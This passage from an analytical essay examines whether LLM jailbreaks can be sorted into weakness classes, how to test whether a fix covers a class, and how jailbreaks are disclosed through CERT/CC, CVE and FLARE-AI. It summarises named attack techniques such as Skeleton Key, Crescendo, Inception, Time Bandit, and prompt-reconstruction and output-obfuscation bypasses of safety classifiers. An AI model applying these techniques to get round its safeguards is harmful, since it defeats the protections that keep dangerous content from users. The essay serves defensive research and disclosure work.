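Outsiders can still vary the prompt. Wei and colleagues did this by keeping the form of an attack but removing the conflict between goals. Such an experiment can show which part of a prompt matters, but many properties of the model could explain why. Outsiders may not even know whether a refusal came from the model or from a safety classifier. The developer can find out by switching off one layer of safeguards at a time, which is probably the easiest version of the intervention test.

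Another option is to study an open model that behaves like the closed one. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares 79 models by their answers alone. These comparisons predicted each model's rate of successful jailbreaks more accurately than the average for all models did, and mostly more accurately than the average for the model's family. They could help outsiders choose a substitute. But Kabir and Tiganj's results are a reason for caution, because two models can be equally easy to misuse for different reasons.

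Outsiders can propose a cause for a closed model's jailbreak, but only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can test it properly. The developer could publish the result without releasing the weights. Readers would need to know what the developer changed, which jailbreaks it reran and how the change affected the model's responses to harmless requests.

### An experiment that could settle the question

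Most of the studies above looked at a set of jailbreaks first and then described the patterns they found. A stronger experiment would fix the classes in advance:

1. Researchers write down the classes. For each one they specify a change to the model that should remove the cause, and a rule for deciding which jailbreaks belong.
2. Other people, who haven't seen the classes, collect new jailbreaks.
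3. Labellers assign each new jailbreak to a class before anyone tests a change.
4. The researchers apply each change separately, and then in combination, to models they used in designing the classes and to models they did not.
5. They rerun every jailbreak after every change, along with harmless requests and a control change of similar size.

Step 5 is important because a change has to be tried on jailbreaks outside its class as well as inside it. The possible results would support different views:

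| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Each change stops new jailbreaks in its own class and few others | Separate classes based on cause |
| Every change stops most jailbreaks in every class | One general weakness, or very few |
| Each change stops only jailbreaks much like those used to design it | Classes no broader than techniques |
| The classes hold only on the models used to design them | Separate entries for different kinds of model |

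Researchers have done parts of this. Kirch and colleagues held out whole kinds of attack, but used them to test predictions rather than repairs. Chowdhury and colleagues settled on their edits before testing them on new requests, but reused the same role-play prompts. Chua and colleagues tested one change against four attacks and repeated the test on larger models, but had no competing change for the attack that the first mostly didn't affect.

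Their work offers a prediction that others could test now. If the link between harm and refusal marks a real boundary between classes, new attacks that leave little harm signal in the model should survive the same training that CodeAttack survived, even if they contain no code.

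## Does a fix cover a whole class, and how can that be checked?

A class of jailbreaks can be useful even if nobody has established its cause. If a fix built from a few members of the class also stops members that weren't used to build it, developers can use one report to prevent many later attacks. Sorting jailbreaks into classes saves no work if every fix stops only the reported prompts. Developers can test whether a fix stops other members of the class without knowing why the attacks work.

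### Narrow fixes in software

Suppose a software vendor learns that someone typed `' OR 'a'='a` into its login form. It could respond in three ways:

1. It could block that exact text. An attacker would then only have to type `' OR 'b'='b`.
2. It could block apostrophes in usernames. This would stop every version that needs an apostrophe there, but it would lock out a user named O'Reilly, and an attacker might still get in through the password field.
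3. It could use parameterised queries for every command, which removes the weakness.

All three repairs stop the reported attack, so a vendor that retests only the original input can't tell a narrow repair from a complete one. Changing one letter of the attack gets past the first repair, and an attack through another field gets past the second. The second repair also mishandles legitimate input such as the name O'Reilly.

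Vendors sometimes make fixes that are too narrow. Amazon stopped AI models from switching off the consent check in one of its Strands tools, then three weeks later published a record for the same problem in another tool. Whether a fix covers the whole class matters more for jailbreaks, because developers have no equivalent of the parameterised query and have to choose among narrower fixes.

### Fixes learned from a single example

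In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much a developer can block after seeing only a few examples of an attack. They assumed that no defence stops every attack. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release, so a developer might do better to watch for new jailbreaks and adapt quickly.

They used six attacks. The defences could learn from a familiar form of each one, and the researchers kept back a variant for testing.

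| Attack | Familiar form | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Another model rewrites the request until it works | Adds translated, misspelled or garbled words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also asks for an agreeable opening |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with faked examples of compliance | Uses more examples |
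| Crescendo | Escalates gradually over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request in one of two ways | Uses Morse code |

All five defences in the study act on the prompt before the model answers. They share a first step, which Peng and colleagues call jailbreak proliferation. A language model reads a successful jailbreak, summarises its strategy, and writes imitations that ask for other harmful things. The researchers generated 1,000 imitations for each attack and gave them to the defences along with harmless prompts.

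The best defence was to fine-tune a safety classifier on this material. Given one example of each attack, it cut the success rate by an average of 99.6% on the familiar forms and 93.6% on the unseen variants. With these reductions, an attack that had worked on half of all requests would work on 0.2% of them in a familiar form and 3.2% as an unseen variant.

Another defence had a language model write search patterns that match the text of known jailbreaks. Like the fine-tuned classifier, it cut the success of the familiar forms more than fifteenfold after one example, but it did considerably worse than the classifier on the unseen variants. A developer that retested only with familiar forms could easily have chosen the weaker defence.

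These results are evidence against the sceptic's view that jailbreaks are unrelated. One example was enough to block many prompts that differed from it, but much of this breadth came from the imitations. Without them, the fine-tuned classifier let through an average of 12% of attacks across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000. In effect, the model that wrote the imitations determined what else belonged to the class.

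Some variants also differ more from the familiar attack than others do. A many-shot prompt with more faked examples is nearly the same attack. Morse code is a much harder test, since the sceptic's argument is that each new encoding needs its own training examples. The 93.6% figure is an average over all six attacks, so it can't show how well the fix carried over to a new encoding. The Skeleton Key variant might not count as a variant in some taxonomies, because the added request for an agreeable opening is a second technique, but Wei and colleagues would attribute both parts of the prompt to competing objectives.

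The attackers in this test also didn't know about the defence, and Peng and colleagues warn that people who did might find ways to exploit it. The classifier's measured rate of false alarms may be slightly too low, because the harmless prompts in the test came from the same public collection as those in its training.

The fix leaves the model unchanged, so these attacks would presumably work as before if someone removed the classifier. Its success therefore shows that the members of a class share features a classifier can detect. That is a reason to group them by technique, but it is little evidence about whether they share a cause. Qi and colleagues did change the model, and their fix worked on a wider range of attacks, including ones that looked nothing like the training examples. It was also less complete, since optimised suffixes still succeeded half as often as before.

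This difference may explain a disagreement about how fast developers can act. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right if Google means correcting the model and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mean blocking the attack.

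### Classifiers that cover a subject

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic defined what to block by its subject instead of the attacker's technique. They started with a "constitution", a set of written rules listing permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and restricted content, such as ways to acquire controlled chemicals. A language model wrote requests and answers for every category. The researchers then used software to translate and paraphrase these and wrap them in known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the result. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

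The second classifier doesn't need to recognise the technique, because a jailbreak is only useful to an attacker if it produces a harmful answer. That is true of both a prompt full of faked examples and one with an optimised suffix, though the two look nothing alike. A fix of this kind can therefore work against jailbreaks from different classes of technique and cause, but only on the subjects its rules cover.

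The researchers offered 405 people rewards of up to $15,000 to find one jailbreak that would make a prototype answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten at even half the detail of an unprotected model. But this prototype refused far more requests than later versions did. A more practical version, trained on rules about chemical weapons, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the researchers had held back for testing, against 14% without the classifiers. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic and 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Unlike the prototype's result, the evidence for this version comes from automated tests, which don't keep looking for a way round it as people do.

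One report first looked like a universal jailbreak of the prototype, but the researchers traced it to a programming error that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The error had an identifiable place in the code, and correcting it would help against every technique, which retraining a classifier could not do.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described two kinds of attack that got past this design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through innocent text and has the model reassemble them. In output obfuscation, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that nobody can interpret it without the prompt. Both worked because neither classifier checked the answer together with the prompt. The researchers therefore replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange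 classifier", which evaluates the answer in the context of the prompt.

This comes close to fixing a whole class, because the researchers identified a property that two techniques exploited and changed it. The property belonged to the safeguard, not the model, which probably made it much easier to find.

They then paid people to attack the new designs. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

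| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries by attackers | Rate per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages, to save computing | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The rate fell by about half, but two successes are very few. If the first two designs were equally robust and each query had the same independent chance of success, a gap at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about one time in four. The totals also combine every technique the attackers tried, so they don't show whether reconstruction and obfuscation in particular became harder, which we would need to know to judge whether the repair covered its class.

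Other evidence from the same tests is a little stronger. Four jailbreaks of the old design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the attackers' own estimates. Only one jailbreak of the exchange classifier did, and it took 100 hours. No one in the reward programme got all eight answers from the two-stage version, although experts outside the programme later did with considerable effort and automated tools. The final design, which also reads the model's own activations, withstood the 1,700 hours of testing that CNAS cited. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system.

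A fix can also be useful without stopping an attack if it forces attackers to use methods that make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy even less.

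Defences that stop known attacks generally do worse once attackers study them and adapt. In The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), the computer scientist Matt Fredrikson says determined people can bypass guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort".

### The Fable 5 classifier

Anthropic trained a classifier against the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks "the specific technique" in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

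The 99% figure applies to one technique. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of prompts in the test, how they differed from Amazon's, or how the classifier performed on related techniques. An outsider can't tell from it whether Anthropic's fix is more like the first login repair or the second.

The announcement acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Katie Moussouris predicted this when she argued that the prompts had worked because they were ordinary defensive requests. If she is right, there is no clear line between the class and legitimate work, and a fix that covered more of the class would also block more people repairing their own code. Anthropic reduces the harm to them by passing blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so they still get an answer.

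This arrangement makes retesting harder, because Opus 4.8 was among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested them. If someone repeats the Amazon prompts and gets a list of vulnerabilities, it may have come from Opus 4.8, in which case the classifier worked. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered them. Anthropic has since promised to notify users when it blocks a request, and testers should record those notices along with the answers.

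### The retest of "Inception"

Another case suggests that a fix may soon stop working even on the original prompts. Inception is a jailbreak that nests one fictional scenario inside another. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, found that it worked on several companies' models with almost the same wording. *Anthropic* (2026), from the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, summarises a complaint by a researcher who reported the jailbreak.

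In July, the researcher and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. He told Anthropic, which marked both as "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market flotation, he tried one of them, Inception, again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. He says Anthropic didn't answer his messages about it.

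This is one person's account, reported second-hand, and it leaves several explanations open. Anthropic may have closed the report without changing anything. It may have fixed one version of Claude and lost the fix in a later one. Or it may have made the jailbreak less reliable without stopping it, so that someone who kept trying would eventually succeed. The subject of the request could also matter. The seven jailbreaks produced information on petrol bombs, methamphetamine and uranium enrichment, and only enrichment clearly falls within the weapons subjects the Constitutional Classifiers were built to cover.

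A log of dated retests would distinguish most of these explanations. It would show whether the prompts failed in August and worked in December, meaning Anthropic lost a fix, or worked throughout, meaning it never had one. Rerunning a handful of saved prompts takes almost no effort, so a developer has little excuse for learning that they work from the person who reported them.

### A procedure for checking a fix

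A developer that wants to call a jailbreak fixed could run five tests.

| Test | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The original prompts, many times each | The fix doesn't work, or works only some of the time |
| Fresh variants from the same class | The fix recognises only the reported wording |
| Jailbreaks from nearby classes | The fix reaches less far, or further, than the class suggests |
| Harmless requests | The fix works by refusing too much |
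| All of these again on every new model | A later change has undone the fix |

Testers should run the same prompts on the system as it was before the fix. If a variant never worked, its failure after the fix isn't evidence that the fix works. Peng and colleagues left the many-shot attack out of their results for GPT-4o because it had never succeeded on that model.

The people who write the fresh variants should not be the ones who built the fix, or they may unconsciously write variants that it can handle. Software can produce variants in large numbers. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the non-profit broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and wrote a program to recombine them. It ran several hundred thousand prompts on four models and estimated what an attacker with the same program would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that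 worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. For SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every subject tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. This is encouraging for classifying attacks by technique, since it suggests that a defence can carry over from one company's product to another's. But the variants come only from building blocks FAR.AI already had, and it deliberately held some attacks back. It calls the result a floor and not a certificate of safety. That caution was justified, because five days later Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

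Testing a fix on nearby classes shows where its effect ends. Cunningham and colleagues note that a classifier can recognise some disguised answers from the output alone, such as those in Base64, but not answers in a private code the attacker set up earlier in the conversation. A list of techniques might well group the two together. Yet a developer that trained its output classifier to read more encodings could pass every test with encodings like Base64 and remain open to private codes.

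The harmless requests should include some that closely resemble the jailbreak, because if the fix affects only requests about debugging, an average over all traffic will hide the damage. For the Fable 5 classifier, a good set would come from the tasks that Moussouris describes in the passage Willison quotes: having a model repair buggy code, explain the reason for the repair, and write tests for it.

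Testers also need to repeat the procedure when the safeguards change, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes rewriting the rules for its biology classifier over several weeks, because the first version was very broad and blocked harmless work. The change was probably good for users, but a jailbreak that failed only because the old classifier was so broad might work again under the same model name.

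### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers draw 300 variants at random from a class, run each one once on the repaired system, and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.01:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If none of the 300 variants succeeds, the testers can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. When no trial succeeds, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If one of the 300 variants succeeds, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

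A rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker doesn't have to stop after one try. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So a fix can pass the test with 300 variants and still leave an attacker with a 63% chance of success in an afternoon of 100 tries. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate per try would have to be below about 0.05%, and showing this would take about 5,800 variants with no successes. For an attacker who makes 1,000 tries, it would take about 58,000. Attackers who use software can make far more than 1,000 tries.

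The same calculation applies to a classifier that blocks 99% of cases, if the remaining 1% would help an attacker. Anthropic says it would not for Fable 5. The calculation also shows why developers combine classifiers with monitoring. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the developer notices and bans the attacker after ten tries, the attacker's total chance of success is under 10%.

These figures hold only if the tries are independent. If a classifier blocks 99% of variants every time and misses the other 1% every time, repeating a blocked prompt a hundred times achieves nothing, but an attacker who finds a missed variant can use it as often as they like. In this situation, testers who run 30 variants ten times each get 300 results, but only 30 are informative, so the upper bound is close to 10%.

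Variants that didn't work before the fix weaken the result too. If only a fifth of the 300 worked on the old system, only 60 test the fix, and the upper bound on the share of such variants that still work is about 5%. Errors by the judge, the program that rates the answers, have a smaller effect. The judge in the MLCommons benchmark rated 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe. With a judge that missed that share, the 1% bound would rise to about 1.2%, provided it missed no more on this kind of jailbreak than on others.

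Checking for false alarms also takes large samples. Anthropic's 2026 system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If a model accepts all 300 harmless requests in a test, its refusal rate is probably below 1%, but that limit is twenty times higher than 0.05%. It would take about 6,000 requests without a refusal to show that the rate is probably below 0.05%.

### Why the class has to define its variants

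Testers can't draw variants at random from a class unless someone has defined which variants belong to it. Suppose a class is called "encoded requests" and a developer's fix blocks all Base64 but no other encoding. One tester puts 300 different harmful requests into Base64. None succeeds, and the tester reports a success rate below 1%. A second tester spreads 300 requests evenly over ten encodings, including Base64, that all worked before the fix, and finds that about 90% still succeed. Both testers followed the procedure, and the name of the class gives no reason to prefer either result.

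A complete list of encodings wouldn't fully solve this, because testers would also have to decide how often to use each one. If an unblocked encoding accounts for one in every thousand variants, a test of 300 random variants will miss it 74% of the time. The 1% bound applies only to the average over the testers' chosen mixture, but an attacker can search for the unblocked encoding and then use it every time. Testing each encoding separately is safer. Ten encodings with 300 variants each would require 3,000 variants, and covering all seventeen leaves of Jailbreak 0.7 in the same way would require 5,100.

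Classes based on causes have a similar problem. The retraining by Qi and colleagues covered the class "harmful openings" well, but it left a gap in the wider class "harmful text anywhere in the answer", which Lyu and colleagues found with their insertions. The experiments don't establish which class is correct, but testing for the wider class revealed a failure that testing for the narrower one would have missed.

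Mismatched generalisation is even harder to test, because an outside tester can't see what the safety training failed to cover and would have to guess which variants to try.

A developer that can define a class after seeing what its fix blocks can always report a complete fix. The rule for producing variants should therefore be written before work on the fix begins, preferably by someone other than the developer. For encodings, the rule might specify which encodings to test, each one's share of the test, and which harmful requests to encode. If an attacker later succeeds with an encoding that the rule left out, the developer can fairly say that the fix passed the test as written, and whoever maintains the rule has to decide whether the new encoding is a missing variant or a new class.

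## Would weakness classes improve disclosure and repair?

A developer can test a fix without telling anyone about the jailbreak. But the same jailbreak may work on other companies' models, and those companies need to know about it, preferably before attackers do. In software, a finder can ask a coordinator to contact every vendor, the vendors can all refer to the flaw by its CVE identifier, and CWE labels let people count how often each kind of mistake recurs. The third point in dispute is whether a list of weaknesses would bring the same benefits to jailbreaks, since jailbreak reports may lead to no action for reasons that labels can't change.

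### From report to repair in software

CVE records come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), of which there are more than 530 (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Under the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0*, a CNA assigns the identifier, writes the record and ideally publishes it when the flaw first becomes public. The CNA can add a CWE label at the same time, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, may add its own assessment.

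One example is the GitLab flaw that let an attacker steal another user's private issue through prompt injection. CIRCL's copy of the flaw's record lists three ranges of vulnerable versions and the label CWE-1427. CISA found no sign that anyone was exploiting it and judged that attackers could not automate the attack, but rated the technical impact as "total". A customer can use this information to decide whether and how soon to update, and GitLab's programmers can look for the same mistake elsewhere in their code.

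MITRE also uses the labels to compile its yearly top 25 list, and larger campaigns use them too. CISA and the FBI, for example, have urged manufacturers to eliminate whole classes of flaw, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows. MITRE's page on AI-specific weaknesses cites a 2023 article in which CISA called AI "no exception" to the rule that software must be secure by design.

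The clearest measured success is in Google's Android operating system. Memory-safety flaws are mistakes such as writing past the end of a buffer or using memory the program has already released. By Google's count, they fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and their yearly number also fell. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in languages such as Rust, which prevent most of these mistakes, while leaving much of the old code unchanged.

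It is hard to say how much the CWE labels contributed to this. Someone had to group the flaws before anyone could see that one kind dominated. Google (2024) estimates that memory-safety bugs account for about 70% of severe vulnerabilities in code written in unsafe languages, and for 75% of the CVEs used in zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no fix yet. These figures are a strong argument for changing languages. But "memory safety" covers many CWE entries, and Google describes the 75% figure as its own internal analysis. A company can sort its own bug reports without public labels. The CVE identifiers may have mattered more, because they let Google count flaws in other companies' products.

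Programmers had also known about memory errors for decades before Android's figures fell, but a practical replacement for C and C++ came more recently. Labels probably helped people measure the problem and argue for spending money on it, but the reduction came from a repair that a company was willing to apply everywhere. SQL injection has both a CWE entry and a known repair, yet it persists. A list of jailbreak weaknesses could help people measure the problem and argue for spending on it, but it would not supply the missing repair.

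### Two jailbreak advisories from CERT/CC

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed vulnerability reports between finders and vendors since 1988. Two of its 2025 advisories covered jailbreaks, which it handled through a process designed for software.

CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) described a jailbreak called "Time Bandit". The attacker sets a conversation in some past period, then gradually moves to forbidden subjects while keeping the historical setting. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the advisory 45 days later, in January.

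When CERT/CC tried the jailbreak, ChatGPT removed the prompt and said it violated the usage policies, but then answered it, several times in a row. One safeguard had apparently detected the attack but couldn't stop the answer. That looks like a different mistake from a model failing to recognise a harmful request, and it is probably easier to repair. It also resembles the programming error in Anthropic's prototype, which kept sending text to users after a classifier had flagged it. The advisory has no place to record this weakness, but "A safeguard detects a violation but doesn't stop the output" would make a good entry in a list of weaknesses, since it describes a mistake, suggests a repair and covers two companies' products.

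The advisory states that OpenAI "has mitigated this vulnerability" and quotes a spokesperson, who thanks the finder but does not describe a specific change. Further down, it lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and says CERT/CC has received no statement from the company.

CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) in April. The first jailbreak, Inception, worked on eight companies' products. In the second, the attacker asks the model how it should not reply, then alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions. It worked on the products of all of those companies except Meta. CERT/CC rated each jailbreak as low in severity on its own, but warned that their reach across products increased the risk.

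| Vendor | Date notified | Recorded status | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | Unknown for both jailbreaks | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | "Not Affected" by Inception, unknown for the other | 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | Unknown for both | None |
| X | 8 April | Unknown for both | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | No entry | No entry |

X had 17 days before publication, while the companies in the top two rows had 50. Microsoft has no vendor entry, although its Copilot is on both lists of vulnerable products. CERT/CC may have contacted Microsoft another way, but the advisory doesn't mention it.

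CERT/CC writes under "Solution" that various vendors have provided statements and "have altered services to prevent the jailbreak". The only statement on record, from DeepSeek, doesn't describe any change already made. Perhaps other vendors replied informally, as OpenAI seems to have done in January. But CERT/CC doesn't specify which companies acted, which of the two jailbreaks they addressed, whether they retrained a model, adjusted a classifier or blocked a phrase, or whether anyone tried a variant afterwards. The finder who later reported that Inception still worked on Claude therefore had no public description of a fix to compare with his result.

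DeepSeek replied that the model had hallucinated the "system prompt" and "internal parameters" shown in the example, so nothing had leaked. It therefore considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than "an architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC listed DeepSeek as "Not Affected" in the vendor entry for Inception but kept it on the list of vulnerable products.

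DeepSeek disagreed about what kind of flaw the jailbreak was, though it didn't deny that the jailbreak worked. CERT/CC had taken the opposite view, that success with almost the same wording on so many products "indicates a systemic weakness". Neither named the weakness. With a shared list of weaknesses, CERT/CC could have proposed an entry and DeepSeek could have explained why it didn't apply. But in March 2025 CERT/CC would have had to guess which entry to propose, because the same wording can work on eight products for many reasons, including similar training methods and data.

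The two advisories also show how hard it is to recognize a jailbreak when it recurs. Time Bandit and Inception both set up an imaginary scenario and then use it to introduce forbidden subjects, and both worked on ChatGPT, but neither advisory mentions the other. They appear to credit the same finder but spell his name differently, so a search for his name could miss one of them. If the two jailbreaks belong to one class, OpenAI's January fix was too narrow. A technique label would have been enough for someone to raise that possibility in April, but not to confirm it or rule it out.

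### Where a finder can report a jailbreak

CERT/CC can at least receive a report about any product. People who report directly to developers often find that jailbreaks are out of scope. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found no reporting channel at 36% of the vendors, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaking, and three of those accepted reports of it. Ten of the fourteen policies that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it, as did all eight that mentioned authorisation flaws in AI systems. Vendors seem most willing to accept reports of AI flaws that look like ordinary software flaws.

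Piao and colleagues also collected the vendors' reasons. Google said that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that complete mitigation may be infeasible. Speaking of AI flaws more generally, Meta said that some can't be reproduced consistently, and OpenAI said that some "cannot be fixed directly". Meta's and OpenAI's points are reasonable objections to handling one jailbreak like one software bug, but weaker objections to recording it, because people will want to keep track of a flaw that nobody can fix directly.

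According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers offering any concrete way to report jailbreaks by August 2026. Both companies run reward programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted into a programme and sign its confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even resolved jailbreaks unless the company consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It isn't clear that participants may tell a third company if their jailbreak also works on its model.

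Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 has very different terms. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, report the same jailbreak to other vendors, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects outside pressure after the June withdrawal, not a difference in danger. The programme shows that a developer can accept reports on terms close to those of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells every vendor privately and publishes after an agreed time.

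Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google wants people to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products and to include the model, the context and other details. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, but they got no acknowledgement and found nowhere to describe a method rather than a single answer. Without the method, Google's staff would struggle to classify a report by technique or by cause.

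Google does have a point about rewards. A company that pays for every working jailbreak may end up paying for many variants of the same one. Weakness classes could help, since the company could pay well for the first jailbreak in a new class and little for others in a known class. But it would have to define the classes before reports arrived, or finders would suspect it of widening them to save money.

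Even where a reporting channel exists, a report may get no real response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed what was then xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included partly redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. Developers also rate the severity of reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish, though the severity scales proposed in 2026 partly address this. Even a perfect list of weaknesses would not solve any of these problems.

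### Why jailbreaks rarely get a CVE identifier

Finders can't easily use the CVE list instead. OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority, but its assignment policy excludes jailbreaks and other "policy bypasses" (OpenAI, 2025). It also generally reserves no identifiers for flaws on OpenAI's own servers. That rule alone would exclude most jailbreaks of ChatGPT, because the safeguards run on those servers. The rule makes sense if a CVE is meant to tell customers to install an update, since nobody has to update ChatGPT, but it works badly for anyone who wants to know whether an old jailbreak has come back.

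The CVE Program has found it difficult to set a general rule. Its AI working group asked members in January 2025 which AI cases deserved an identifier and got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). The group published guidance in a blog post on 18 February and was working with MITRE's CWE group on new and revised AI entries (CVE Program, 2025). By October it had a draft playbook that covered prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the group's view that most issues arise in applications, not in the models themselves. The minutes also mention a need for precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, roughly the difficulty Christey recorded in 2006.

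NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case for not assigning CVEs to models. In SQL injection, the database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passes it unsafe commands. NVIDIA thinks a jailbroken model is similar, because it applies its training while the application around it fails to detect or limit hostile input. The company would ask whether an identifier helps users find and repair a flaw in one model, or is "simply restating a class of attacks that apply to all models". Its one possible exception is a model deliberately poisoned during training, because the harmful behaviour then belongs to particular files.

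This argument works well against issuing a CVE to every model that anyone can jailbreak, but much less well against a list of weaknesses, since CWE exists to record what many products have in common. The comparison with a database is also imperfect, because Qi and colleagues made a model harder to jailbreak by retraining it, with no application around it. Referring to "all models" also obscures large differences between them. FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 far cheaper to break than two of its competitors. A record of that difference would help a customer choose between those products, whether or not anyone called it a vulnerability.

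### FLARE-AI and 0DIN

FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool released in July 2026, lets someone who finds a flaw notify multiple organisations by filling in one form. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate that notifying a dozen organisations separately might take a day or more.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) based the design in *FLARE-AI* on a survey of 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. They found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or share them with competitors. The systems also sort reports differently. OpenAI's form for harmful content uses kinds of harm, CISA's uses kinds of impact, 0DIN's uses tactics, and CERT/CC's has no categories. If someone reported the same jailbreak to all four, nobody could match the records without reading the full text.

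The FLARE-AI form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form directs reports of such material to the proper authorities instead of accepting them. The three answers determine which questions follow. Of up to 30 fields, only six are required. The finder then gets a machine-readable report and chooses who should receive it. The tool suggests recipients based on the product named, and by default it keeps no copy of the report.

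One recipient is CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, CERT/CC's experts will review the reports and arrange disclosure with the companies concerned if they think it is warranted, and they can also issue CVE identifiers and advisories. For now, the tool is a demonstration that sends reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers test early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, but the study leaves the effect on reporting rates and repairs to future research.

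FLARE-AI takes its flaw categories from OWASP's top-ten lists of AI problems, which are too short and general to distinguish one kind of jailbreak from another. However, anyone who runs the tool can replace its categories, so it could include weakness labels once a list worth using exists.

0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, has records that come closer to what a tracking system needs. One of them, *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Essay Title" Tactic*, describes in a single sentence how the attacker supplies an essay title and asks the model to complete the essay. The record gives scores for seven models on the same illegal-drugs test, from 45 for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 86 for two Mistral models. It also has a permanent identifier and separate dates for disclosure (March 2025) and publication (October 2025).

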